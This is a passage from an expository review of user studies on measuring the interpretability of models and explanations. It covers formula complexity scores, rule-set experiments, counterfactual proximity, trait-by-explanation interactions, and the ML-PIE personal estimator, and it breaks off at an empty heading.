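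The score is also less reliable for formulas unlike those in the survey. A sum of 15 variables scores 66.3, about the same as sin(cos(x)) on the more generous count. But the survey's formulas had at most four different variables, so it didn't test how people cope with 15, and even the sum of five is a slight extrapolation. Multiplying the five variables instead of adding them also gives 75.3, because the model doesn't distinguish between arithmetic operations, though I suspect most people find it harder to multiply five numbers in their heads than to add them.

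Most importantly for a common measure, each sample is an average of at least ten answers, so the R² of 0.545 describes how well the model predicts averages. Predicting one person's answers would be harder. Virgolin and colleagues asked about expertise but didn't analyze the results by it, because they had too few respondents and expertise was unevenly distributed among them. If engineers found nested sines easy and everyone else found them impossible, the formula would still contain a single compromise coefficient. The personal estimator in ML-PIE, which Virgolin and colleagues published a year later, was partly a response to this limitation.

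They also used the learned score to search for formulas. Their program evolved 1,000 candidates over 100 generations, selecting for low error and either a high learned score or a small size. They ran both versions 50 times on each of 13 data sets. Among the more accurate formulas, those found with the learned score had significantly lower error on new data than those found with size on nine of the data sets. They were often longer but usually contained fewer non-arithmetic operations.

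The gain in accuracy is useful, but it doesn't show that the formulas are easier to read. Virgolin and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity, because a score with four components keeps more kinds of formula in the population than size alone does. They judged the new formulas "arguably more interpretable" by inspecting them, and did not run another test with users.

### Operations, lines and new concepts

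Friedler and colleagues tested their operation count on people. They recruited 1,000 participants and analysed the 930 who got a simple addition question right and said they had answered to the best of their ability. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that the model converts into a probability) and a small neural network with three hidden nodes. For each model, participants worked out the yes-or-no output for one input, then worked it out again after one of the input values had changed slightly. The data were artificial, so participants could not draw on knowledge of a particular field.

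| Share of participants correct | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time on each input and 25% of the time on both. Friedler and colleagues concluded that trees were the easiest to use and neural networks the hardest, although logistic regression and neural networks did not differ significantly on the original input. The neural network's result on the changed input did not differ significantly from guessing.

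People took longer as the number of operations rose. Accuracy fell clearly as the count rose for decision trees, but there was no clear trend within logistic regression or within neural networks. The operation counts of logistic regression and neural networks did not overlap, so it is hard to separate the effect of more operations from the effect of model type. The count therefore predicts time better than it predicts mistakes, and there is only weak evidence that it can compare models of different types.

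The display probably mattered too. Participants saw the tree as a diagram but the other two models as worksheets, with boxes for each multiplication and addition. The worksheets let people with no training calculate a network's output by hand. Filling one in tests whether they can carry out the steps, which is one part of simulatability, but someone can do that correctly without knowing what the network does.

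Some parts of a model take longer to process than others. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured the effects of several kinds of complexity separately. Participants read rule sets about the foods that aliens like or the medicines that suit them, a fictional setting that kept participants from relying on what they already knew. They had to predict a recommendation, check whether a given one was right, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change the answer.

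One set of experiments varied the number and length of the rules, another introduced new concepts, and the rest varied how often the same condition appeared. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. For example, a medical rule set might define "at risk" as "over 55 or a smoker" and then use "at risk" in later rules. This makes those rules shorter than writing "over 55 or a smoker" each time, but the reader must look up and remember the definition.

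The table gives the estimated change in seconds per question, among people who answered correctly.

| Change to the rule set | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's output | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more appearance of each condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

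A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines, though the two estimates come from different participants. The effect of repeated conditions was too small to distinguish from zero. A measure that counts only lines would therefore miss the kind of complexity that slows people down most. People were also faster when they read the concepts in full than when they had to look up their names, which Lage and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that separate definitions may make a rule set harder to scan, in which case better highlighting could remove the difference.

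None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people who found a rule set difficult may have taken longer instead of making more mistakes. Like the operation count, these results reflect effort more than ability. A doctor with two minutes per patient may not have the extra time, and could well make more mistakes as a result.

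The kind of question made a large difference. In the medical version of the experiment on length, questions about a change in circumstances took 21 seconds longer than simple predictions, and people got more of them wrong. But each kind of complexity affected the three tasks in broadly the same way. Of the 21 effects that were significant for foods, medicines or both, 19 clearly went in the same direction in both settings, and none clearly reversed. Lage and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that there are general principles for designing explanations.

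This is some of the best evidence for a common measure, but the design made agreement more likely. The food and medicine questions had the same logical structure and differed mainly in their words. An on-screen dictionary defined every category, which removed differences in vocabulary that could have made readers disagree. The analysis includes only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. Lage and colleagues had good reason to exclude people who were rushing through for the payment, but this also removed people who tried but found the rules too hard. The results show that a common measure can work across two topics for people who can already use the rules and are given the same definitions.

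### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A measure can predict performance on one task and fail on another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Half of the participants with a model saw its coefficients, and the others saw a black box. All of them saw the same information about the apartments, and the models made the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so any differences in behaviour on those apartments came from how the researchers presented the model.

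In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients made the best guesses, as we would expect from the usual measures of size. But those who saw all eight coefficients made the worst guesses, even worse than people who saw a black box. Reducing the number of features mattered much more when people could see the coefficients, so the number of features doesn't have a fixed effect.

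The small, clear model did not help people decide when to trust it. On ordinary apartments, people who used it followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature black box did, even though copying the model would have made them more accurate on average.

The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected the prediction less than people with a black box did, even though they could see how much the model added for each bathroom. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median.

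Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they added an on-screen note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between clear and black-box models essentially disappeared. In the third, people made their own estimates before seeing any model, and those with clear models then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. The models were the same throughout, so a function m(model) would have to give the same score in all four experiments, even though the order of the tasks and the added note changed what people could do.

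Seeing the coefficients of a two-feature model helped these participants predict its output but made them worse at correcting its large error on the odd apartment. The second effect came from the coefficients, not the number of features, so it doesn't show that smaller models make errors harder to catch. All of the participants were lay people, and an estate agent might have spotted the third bathroom at once.

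### When longer rules seem more plausible

If short models are easier to use, people might also find them more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences* tested this with pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the long rule classified it as edible if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Participants said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it.

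The first experiment collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules. People tended to find longer rules more plausible for mushrooms and the quality of living in cities, where the correlations between length and plausibility (Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 to 1) were 0.37 and 0.20. For traffic accidents and films, the correlations were 0.05 and −0.01, which are indistinguishable from zero. People did not prefer the shorter rules overall in any of the four fields.

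Some participants may have misread the word "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests don't all have to be both. A reader who interprets a rule's conditions this way will think that each extra condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it actually makes the rule narrower. The second experiment therefore added test questions that people could answer only if they understood "and" in its logical sense. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but not for mushrooms (0.28). There were only ten pairs of mushroom rules, so the remaining effect may be due more to those particular rules than to length in general.

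These results are compatible with the finding that longer rules take more time to use, because participants in *On Cognitive Preferences* judged whether a rule seemed believable and were not tested on whether they could apply it. For example, a single smell may be an easy test for whether a mushroom is edible but still seem like a weak reason to eat it. Size is therefore a poor predictor of which rules people will accept, even where it predicts well how quickly they can apply them.

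The experiments also give a reason to measure understanding separately from acceptance. When a third group could see how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered, people preferred rules with a higher success rate (0.24), but the number of films made no clear difference (−0.08). In one pair, a rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and another for 29 of 55 (53%). A difference of one percentage point means almost nothing with only 55 films, so someone who prefers the second rule because of it has understood both rules but not the evidence behind them.

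Earlier studies of size also gave mixed results, partly because they measured different things. *On Cognitive Preferences* describes a study by Huysmans and colleagues (2011) in which people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently with larger models. In another 2011 study, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students which models they found more understandable. The students chose larger models for data about employment, which they were likely to know something about, and smaller ones for data about contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps can help when people know the subject. But their study recorded which models students felt they understood better, and a familiar topic can make people overestimate their understanding.

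### Proximity and the changes people would choose

Common measures also score explanations of single decisions. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed the outcome, such as "the bank would have approved your loan if you earned $4,000 more". Counterfactuals are usually compared by proximity, which favours the smallest total change. This total is calculated by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and adding up the results.

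Suppose incomes in the data span $490,000 and loans span $49,000. Raising the applicant's income by $4,900 has a proximity of 0.01, and asking for $4,900 less has a proximity of 0.1. Smaller is better, so the higher income ranks first. But most applicants could reduce the loan immediately, while a raise depends on their employer. Weighted proximity multiplies each change by how hard it is to make. If income has a weight of 20 and the loan a weight of 1, the values become 0.2 and 0.1, and the smaller loan ranks first.

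*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) compared common measures with people's choices. In a pilot study, 20 online workers each considered 20 rejected loan applications and chose between two possible changes to each. Their choices matched ordinary proximity in 63.81% of cases and weighted proximity in only about 36%. Weighted proximity is the more detailed measure, but it used one set of weights that the researchers had picked for everyone, and it did much worse because the participants disagreed with those weights. One participant, for example, would rather move from a private-sector job to a government one than ask for a smaller loan.

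The researchers included only pairs on which the two measures favored different options, so the 63.81% figure doesn't measure how often proximity agrees with people across all pairs.

In the main study, 41 people each completed two interviews. In the first, each person made 25 choices between pairs of changes, which Choudhury and colleagues used to estimate weights for how hard that person found it to change each feature. In the second, each person made 15 new choices between an option with better ordinary proximity and one that was better by their own weights. On average, people chose the option that was better by their own weights 80.2% of the time, and only two chose it less than half the time.

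Choudhury and colleagues then combined these personal weights with personal limits. One participant would not consider any credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Their model removes options beyond a person's limits, then picks the remaining option with the best weighted proximity. It correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.37%). The 32 cases came from 369 scenarios in the same interviews the researchers had used to develop the model, and they note that the result may partly reflect overfitting.

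The two headline figures, 63.81% and 84.37%, come from different people and different kinds of choice, so they do not show how a common measure and a personal one perform on the same test. The 80.2% is better evidence, since it compares personal weights directly with ordinary proximity. To measure how much of the gain comes from making the weights personal, we would also need to compare them with one good set of weights for everyone. The first interview offers a rough comparison, because one option in each pair was better by common weights based on the pilot. Most participants chose that option only 40% to 60% of the time. But those weights came from just 20 people, and a larger sample might have produced better ones.

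The study also measured which changes people would be willing to make, which is different from whether they understood the explanation. Someone can understand that a master's degree would get them the loan and still not intend to study for one. The results are strong evidence that people differ in what they find feasible, but only indirect evidence about interpretability.

### Language models in place of readers

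Tests with people are slow, so researchers have started to use language models instead. This is especially common for features inside neural networks, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers hope correspond to recognisable concepts. One language model writes a description of a feature, such as "mentions of blood pressure". Another uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The description scores higher when these predictions are more accurate.

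This is forward simulation with a machine in place of the person, so the score depends on which machine reads the description. It can also depend on the instructions, the choice of texts and other parts of the procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that such choices in the pipeline account for most of the variance in the scores. If so, the scores of two features can't be compared directly when they come from different procedures, because a difference may reflect the procedures more than the descriptions.

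Some evidence suggests that people agree with the scores. When Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, they asked people to rank several descriptions of the same feature. People tended to prefer the descriptions with higher scores, and more consistently when the gap was larger. But these were preferences, and people sometimes prefer explanations that help them less. A language model may also recognise a technical term in a description that most readers would have to look up. A more direct test would give people and the language model the same descriptions and texts, and check whether the descriptions that help the model predict best also help people predict best.

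## Does the best model or explanation change with the person and the task?

Most of the user studies so far averaged their results over all participants. Even if a group finds one rule set easier than another on average, some members may find it harder. To detect this, researchers have to test for an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing the model or its explanation depends on who is using it.

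### Main effects, interactions and reversals

Suppose a tutoring program gives students hints, and half of the students can also read why they received each hint. A researcher measures how much each student learns and how conscientious they are (roughly, how diligent and organised). The table gives two invented cases. Learning is the number of marks a student gained divided by the number still available to them.

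| | Without explanations | With explanations | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, less conscientious | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| Case A, more conscientious | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| Case B, less conscientious | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Case B, more conscientious | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

In case A, conscientious students learn more with or without explanations. The trait has only a main effect, a difference in level, so the program should explain its hints to everyone. In case B, explanations help one group of students and harm the other. If the groups are the same size, average learning is 45% in both columns, and a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that explanations make no difference.

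The usual test fits an equation to the results:

learning = a + b × trait + c × explanation + d × trait × explanation

Here, the trait is 0 for less conscientious students and 1 for the others, and explanation is 0 for students who don't get one and 1 for those who do. In case A, a is 40, b is 10, c is 5 and d is 0. In case B, a is 40, b and c are both 10, and d is −20. The interaction is d, the difference between the two effects in the last column. If everyone in a study gets the same explanation, the researcher can estimate the effect of the trait but not d.

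An interaction can exist without a rank reversal. Suppose explanations raise one group from 50% to 60% correct and another from 90% to 94%. The first group gains more in percentage points, but the second gains proportionally more in odds (right answers per wrong answer), which rise from 1 to 1.5 in the first group and from 9 to about 15.7 in the second. Which group benefits more depends on the scale, but explanations help both groups on either scale. In contrast, no change of scale that keeps the scores in order can remove a crossover like case B. To establish a crossover, a researcher has to rule out chance for both the gain and the loss.

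Testing whether an explanation's effect changes with the person or the task takes many participants. A study estimates the average effect by comparing two halves of the sample, but it estimates the interaction (how much that effect changes) by comparing four quarters. With equal groups, the interaction's standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is twice as large, so a study needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as big as the average effect.

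### One explanation, 149 readers

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set of null results on personal traits. In the study, 149 participants checked online comments that an AI system had labelled toxic or non-toxic. For each comment, a local surrogate listed the ten words that mattered most to the label, with their weights. In one comment, an insult had a weight of 0.829 and no other word had more than 0.03. Participants later took a 12-question test, worth 15 marks, on how the system worked.

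Nimmo and colleagues examined age, gender, experience of AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness (curiosity about new ideas) predicted test scores, with older and more open participants scoring lower. With personality held constant, someone 30 years older scored about 1.7 marks lower on average. Gender and experience of AI predicted neither the scores nor how much people engaged with the explanations, trusted the system or thought they understood it. The test of experience was weak, though, because most participants rated theirs between 1 and 4 out of 10. How well people thought they understood the system was almost uncorrelated with their test scores (a correlation of 0.01).

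Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and they question personalising explanations by fine-grained traits. The results do count against the idea that personality strongly affects how well people understand explanations of this kind. However, everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the study could show whether some people understood it better than others but not whether different kinds suit different people. The data would look the same even if older people did better with a list of similar comments than with word weights, and younger people did worse. The link with age doesn't support personalisation either, since a clearer explanation might help everyone by the same amount.

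Age and the five personality traits together accounted for only 11% of the variation in test scores. The rest could be chance or differences between people that a personality questionnaire doesn't capture, such as whether they have used a similar tool. Researchers can look for such differences without specifying a trait by having each person answer many questions with each of two explanations.

Comparisons of how well each person does with different explanations have to allow for chance. Suppose everyone has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, whichever explanation they see, and answers 20 questions with each of two explanations. The gap between a person's two scores would still have a standard deviation of about 15.5 percentage points, and roughly 63% of people would score at least 10 points higher with one explanation than with the other. The gaps are evidence of real differences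 between people only if they spread more widely than this. If their standard deviation were 20 points, real differences would account for a standard deviation of about 13 points (20² minus 15.5² is roughly 160, and the square root of 160 is 12.6).

### Who opens an explanation, and who learns from it

Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) report results something like case B in *Toward Personalized XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI). Their tutoring program teaches an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, in which every value has to fit a set of conditions. It monitors how students use its tools, predicts which of them will learn little and gives those students hints, such as to press the reset button less often. One group could open as many as six pages explaining why they had received a hint and how the program had chosen it, while a control group got only the hints.

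Of the 72 students, 25 did so well that the program never gave them a hint. Another six had access to explanations but never opened one. This left 24 students who read explanations to compare with 17 who had none. On average, the first group gained 49% of the marks available to them and the second 45%, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations that chance could easily produce (p = 0.7).

Conati and colleagues also found that the effect of explanations on learning varied with students' conscientiousness (p = 0.035). Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations, while more conscientious students tended to learn less with them. This interaction accounted for about 11% of the variation that the rest of the statistical model left unexplained. They hypothesize that conscientious students follow hints even without explanations, while others need a reason to.

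If the pattern is real, it is a rank reversal in performance, but between an explanation and no explanation, not between two explanations. Another caveat is that the students learned the algorithm, not how the tutoring program worked. Students who had read explanations trusted the hints more and found them more helpful than the control group did, but they were not significantly more likely to say they understood why they had received the hints.

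There are several reasons to doubt the pattern. Conati and colleagues tested 11 traits one at a time, from visual memory to two kinds of curiosity, and did not correct for the number of traits. If none of the traits had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 11, or about 0.0045, and the p-value for the interaction with conscientiousness is well above that. Conati and colleagues also don't report whether the gain in one group and the loss in the other are each distinguishable from zero.

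The sample is also small. If we split the 41 students evenly by conscientiousness, the interaction would have a standard error of about 0.63 standard deviations. It could reach significance only if the estimated effects in the two halves differed by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is a huge difference for a few pages of text to make. Conati and colleagues used the full range of trait scores, which is more efficient, but the difficulty is similar. So even if conscientiousness does matter, its effect would be significant in a study of this size mainly when chance had exaggerated it.

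Leaving out the six students who never opened an explanation may also have biased the comparison, because the control group still included students who would have ignored explanations if given them.

Conati and colleagues found a second crossover, between explanations and reading proficiency. Good readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, and weaker readers found them more confusing (p = 0.0016). The study measured how confused people felt, so this result doesn't show that weaker readers understood less. With 11 traits and nine questionnaire items, there were 99 possible interactions, and about five would have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. The interaction with reading proficiency is more believable than the one with conscientiousness, because its p-value is much lower and it makes sense that pages of text would burden weaker readers. It also suggests a simple remedy,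 shortening the text for everyone.

The most studied trait is need for cognition, a person's inclination towards mental effort. Among the 24 students in one study who opened explanations, those with a higher need for cognition spent longer looking at them (p = 0.008). Attention ranged from less than a second to 140 seconds per hint. This main effect on attention doesn't show that the explanations worked better for one kind of student.

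Conati and colleagues describe two studies of a music recommender by Martijn Millecamp and colleagues. In one, people had to open the explanations themselves, and their need for cognition changed how the explanations affected their confidence in the playlists they built. In the other, the explanations were always on the screen, and this effect did not appear. Need for cognition may therefore affect whether people read an explanation more than what they get out of it, although a significant result in one study and none in the other could also be chance. Both studies measured perceptions, and neither tested whether people could predict what the recommender would suggest.

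Conati and colleagues also describe an experiment by James Schaffer and colleagues with an assistant for a simple decision game. Explanations helped people who said they were bad at the game and made no difference to people who were overconfident about their ability. The benefit depended on the person, but neither group did better without explanations, so showing them to everyone would have taken only a little of the overconfident players' time.

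### A different trait each time

The traits that matter differ from study to study. In Millecamp's second study, openness and musical sophistication mattered instead of need for cognition. Other studies that Conati and colleagues review found effects of neuroticism and of whether people make decisions rationally or intuitively. A music recommender and a camera shop may call for different traits, but the same pattern would appear if researchers measured many traits and reported the ones that happened to reach significance.

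Readers of the published results often can't tell these apart, because a paper that reports one interaction may not say how many others the researchers tried. Conati and colleagues list every trait they measured, and Nimmo and colleagues report the coefficients for traits that predicted nothing, so readers can judge their results more fairly. The best check is to name the trait and the direction of the effect in advance, then test them on new people. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* moves towards this by describing a new study of the same tutoring program, in which the explanations were adapted to students low in need for cognition and conscientiousness.

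Null results need the same care. Nimmo and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 117 participants to detect effects of a given size, and acknowledge that their tests may miss very small ones. A sample large enough to detect a main effect can still be much too small to detect an interaction. When a small study finds no interaction, it is useful to ask how large an interaction the study could have missed.

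### Knowledge of AI

People who have studied AI might prefer different explanations from those who haven't. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 undergraduates on an AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food.

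The robots moved identically and differed only in how they explained themselves. One gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language. Another stated each action without a reason, as in "I will move right". The third displayed only the program's numerical estimates of how good each possible action was, without labels matching the numbers to the actions. Participants ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence and friendliness, and on their own confidence in each robot and willingness to give it a second chance.

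The AI students and the people without a background in AI did not differ significantly in how they ranked the robot that gave reasons, which came first overall. People without a background in AI had about twice the AI students' odds of giving a higher rank to the robot that stated its actions, and the AI students had about 2.15 times the other group's odds of giving a higher rank to the numerical robot.

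The effect of the type of explanation therefore depends on background, but the two groups' rankings hardly reverse. Both groups found the robot that stated its actions more understandable than the one that showed numbers. The AI students ranked the numerical robot above the action-stating one only on intelligence, where the other group had no detectable preference among the three robots. A common ranking of understandability, with reasons first, actions second and numbers last, would therefore fit both groups.

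These rankings are also only preferences. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in the numbers, and that the AI students were more inclined to over-trust them. The students couldn't have known which action each number referred to, so their higher opinion of the numerical robot can't have come from understanding it better. A personal measure based on such rankings would give an explanation a higher score for looking technical.

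Rankings also can't show whether the AI students found all three robots easier to understand than the other group did, because a difference that applied to all three wouldn't change their order. To see whether a background in AI helps people understand the robots, researchers would need to score both groups on the same test, such as predicting a robot's next move.

### Text, graphics and knowledge of the subject

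Maxwell Szymanski, Martijn Millecamp and Katrien Verbert tested understanding in *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (2021), where they gave lay people and experts explanations of a model's predictions as graphics or as text. The two groups differed strongly. Lay users preferred the graphics but did significantly worse with them, so a personal measure learned from their choices would have favored the less effective format.

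This is a conflict between preference and performance among lay users. The ranking of the formats would reverse between the groups only if experts did better with graphics than with text. Szymanski and colleagues then combined the two formats, and people understood the combined version better than graphics alone. The improvement was particularly clear for lay users, and the combined version was no harder to use. A single explanation may therefore suit both groups better than separate ones, at least when one format can make up for the weaknesses of another.

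Knowing the subject is different from knowing about AI or charts. In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), Xinru Wang and Ming Yin compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks. Most people have some ideas about the first, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, but few about the second, predicting which type of tree covers a patch of forest. They tested whether each explanation helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain and trust it when it was right.

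On the first task, the most successful explanations listed how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction. On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none of the three aims. This suggests that some explanations work only for people who can connect them to something they already know. Most people can judge whether a model should give great weight to a defendant's prior offences, but few can judge how much weight it should give to a forest's elevation.

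However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the person from that of the task, because Wang and Yin varied knowledge by changing the subject, which also changed the data and the model. A better test would have foresters and probation officers each do both tasks. If knowledge of the subject matters, foresters should benefit more from the explanations about trees, and probation officers from those about defendants. The existing results show that the benefit of an explanation depends on the task, with some signs that it also depends on knowledge. The difference is mostly a loss of benefit, not a reversal.

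### Culture

Most of these experiments recruited from a narrow range of countries. All of Ehsan and colleagues' participants were in the United States, and Nimmo and colleagues accepted only residents of countries where most people speak English. Uwe Peters and Mary Carman reviewed more than 200 user studies for *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) and found the same tendency across the field. Most of the studies did not consider cultural differences and sampled only Western populations, but drew conclusions about people in general. They also looked at more than 30 literature reviews, most of which did not point out the problem.

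An earlier review found that most papers gave no reason for their sample size and generalised beyond the population they had studied. Papers with broader conclusions did not tend to have larger samples. A claim about "users" might therefore be based on a few dozen people in one country.

Psychological research gives a reason to expect that people from different cultures will prefer different explanations. People from individualist Western countries tend to explain behaviour more by a person's character, while people from more collectivist countries tend to explain it more by the situation. A borrower in one country might then be satisfied with "you missed two payments" as the reason for a refused loan, while a borrower in another might want to know more about the circumstances.

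But such research concerns how people explain human behaviour, so it is weak evidence about whether they can predict the output of a decision tree. Peters and Carman show that researchers have rarely looked for cultural differences, which isn't evidence that the best model changes from one culture to another. A direct test would give the same models and carefully translated questions to readers in several countries, and look for an interaction between country and model in the share of correct answers.

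### The same person with another task

The evidence that the ranking changes between tasks is stronger. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing a small model's coefficients helped people predict its output but made them worse at correcting a large mistake it made. The ranking by performance therefore reversed between the two tasks, though a simple warning essentially removed the reversal.

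The best explanation may change from one output to the next. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) describes an earlier experiment on a text classifier. An explanation of why the classifier gave its output was suitable when the output matched what people expected. When the output surprised them, neither that explanation nor a counterfactual one seemed suitable.

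In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to map these differences more systematically. They surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with investing experience. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and all the online workers considered an investment adviser. Participants rated the importance of 12 criteria for each of several uses of an explanation, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

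The table gives the average ratings for three of the criteria: faithfulness (whether an explanation is true to how the AI works), comprehensibility (whether it is easy to understand) and completeness (whether it covers everything the AI uses). Only experts rated the first use.

| Use of the explanation | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving or debugging the model | 4.61 | 3.94 | 3.67 |
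| Assessing what the AI can do | 4.10 | 4.24 | 3.45 |
| Making a decision with its advice | 4.22 | 4.07 | 3.34 |
| Adjusting how it behaves | 4.31 | 3.72 | 3.76 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 4.19 | 4.04 |
| Auditing the model | 4.66 | 3.60 | 4.28 |

The importance experts gave to the criteria changed significantly with the use (p = 0.038). Participants cared most about ease of understanding when assessing an AI's abilities, and were more willing to give it up in an audit, where they wanted a full and accurate account. One expert said comprehensibility could be lower when a user is adjusting a system, because the user "has time to stop and think for a while".

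People consistently gave high ratings to two other criteria: whether an explanation shows how uncertain the AI is, and whether it is open about its own limitations. Compactness came near the bottom overall, at 3.22, although counts of size and sparsity are among the most common proxies for interpretability. Liao and colleagues suggest that comprehensibility may be closer to what people want, because a short explanation isn't always easy to understand.

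Liao and colleagues propose using the ratings as weights. Suppose a short explanation has invented scores of 0.9 for comprehensibility and 0.5 for completeness, and a long one has 0.5 and 0.9. For assessing what the AI can do, the short explanation gets 4.24 × 0.9 + 3.45 × 0.5 = 5.54 and the long one gets 5.23. For an audit, the short one gets 5.38 and the long one gets 5.65. The order reverses only because the task changed, since the calculation uses no information about the individual reader.

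The reversal depends on treating people's opinions as weights. A rating of 4.24 for comprehensibility does not measure how much it contributes to anyone's success, and Liao and colleagues warn that people may behave differently from what they say in a survey. Someone who gave comprehensibility little weight in an audit might change their mind after missing a fault because an explanation was too hard to read.

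The type of application had no significant effect on the experts' ratings in the survey, which seems to count against Rudin's view that interpretability depends on the domain. But the survey had only about seven experts per application, so it could easily have missed an effect, and it left out low-stakes fields.

Experts and online workers differed in their overall priorities (p = 0.002), but not significantly in how those priorities shifted from one use to another. The online workers, who would use the explanations, valued personalisation more than the experts, who study them. They gave explanations tailored to their own needs and preferences an average rating of 3.88, compared with 3.14 from the experts.

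## Can a measure of interpretability be learned for one person?

Researchers can ask someone to compare models and have a program look for a scoring function that reproduces the answers, so they don't have to guess which traits affect how people read models. But most people will answer only a few dozen questions, and a measure based on so few answers may reflect chance as much as the person.

### How ML-PIE works

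ML-PIE, which Virgolin and colleagues published in 2021, learns a personal measure while it searches for formulas that fit a data set. A run takes about ten minutes.

The search starts with 256 small random formulas. In each of 50 generations, the program swaps parts between promising formulas, makes random changes and keeps the best results. It judges formulas by their error on the data and by a score from a small neural network that estimates interpretability. The program doesn't combine these two measures into one number, so a run ends with a set of formulas from which the user can choose. Within this set, a more accurate formula always has a worse interpretability score.

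Meanwhile, a web page shows the user two formulas from the search, and the user clicks on the one they find more interpretable. The network adjusts, and another pair appears. The search continues whether or not the user answers.

The network receives six numbers that describe each formula, not the formula itself. The first four follow the 2020 survey formula: size, number of operations, number of non-arithmetic operations and length of the longest chain of non-arithmetic operations. The other two are the number of constants and the number of different variables.

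One run produced the formula (x₁₂ ÷ −2.75) × −0.25. It has five components, two operations, two constants and one variable, so the network receives (5, 2, 0, 0, 2, 1). Two other formulas, x₁₀ − x₁₁ and x₂ + x₀, both become (3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2), so the network can't learn that someone finds one easier than the other, whatever the variables stand for.

From the six numbers, the network calculates a score ψ between −1 and 1. After each click, it adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

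loss = l × (ψ₁ − ψ₂)

Here, l is −1 if the user chose the first formula and 1 if they chose the second. Suppose the network scores two formulas at 0.2 and 0.5, but the user clicks on the first. The loss is −1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.3. If the adjustment changes the scores to 0.4 and 0.3, the loss falls to −0.1. The scores of other formulas with similar features also change, so a few dozen clicks can produce a ranking of thousands of formulas.

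The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 0.1 to both wouldn't change it. The estimator can therefore represent two users ranking formulas in opposite orders, but not one user finding all of them harder than the other user does. If an engineer and a nurse both find one formula easier than another, they click on the same one, even if the nurse can't follow either. ML-PIE could therefore help a hospital choose which formula to give the nurse, but not show whether she could use it.

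ML-PIE asks the user about the formulas whose scores are most uncertain, because those answers should be the most informative. It estimates the uncertainty with dropout, which switches off a random quarter of the network's internal units each time it scores a formula, so repeated passes give different scores. ML-PIE makes ten passes per formula and takes their mean as the score and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. For example, passes that alternate between 0.1 and 0.3 have the same mean, 0.2, as passes that alternate between −0.4 and 0.8, but the standard deviation is 0.1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

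Before the first question, the network warms up by training on the scores that the 2020 survey formula gives to 100 random formulas, stopping when its uncertainty starts to fall. Without this warm-up, the early generations would evolve towards a random measure of interpretability, and a user who answered few questions would never correct it.

### What a click records

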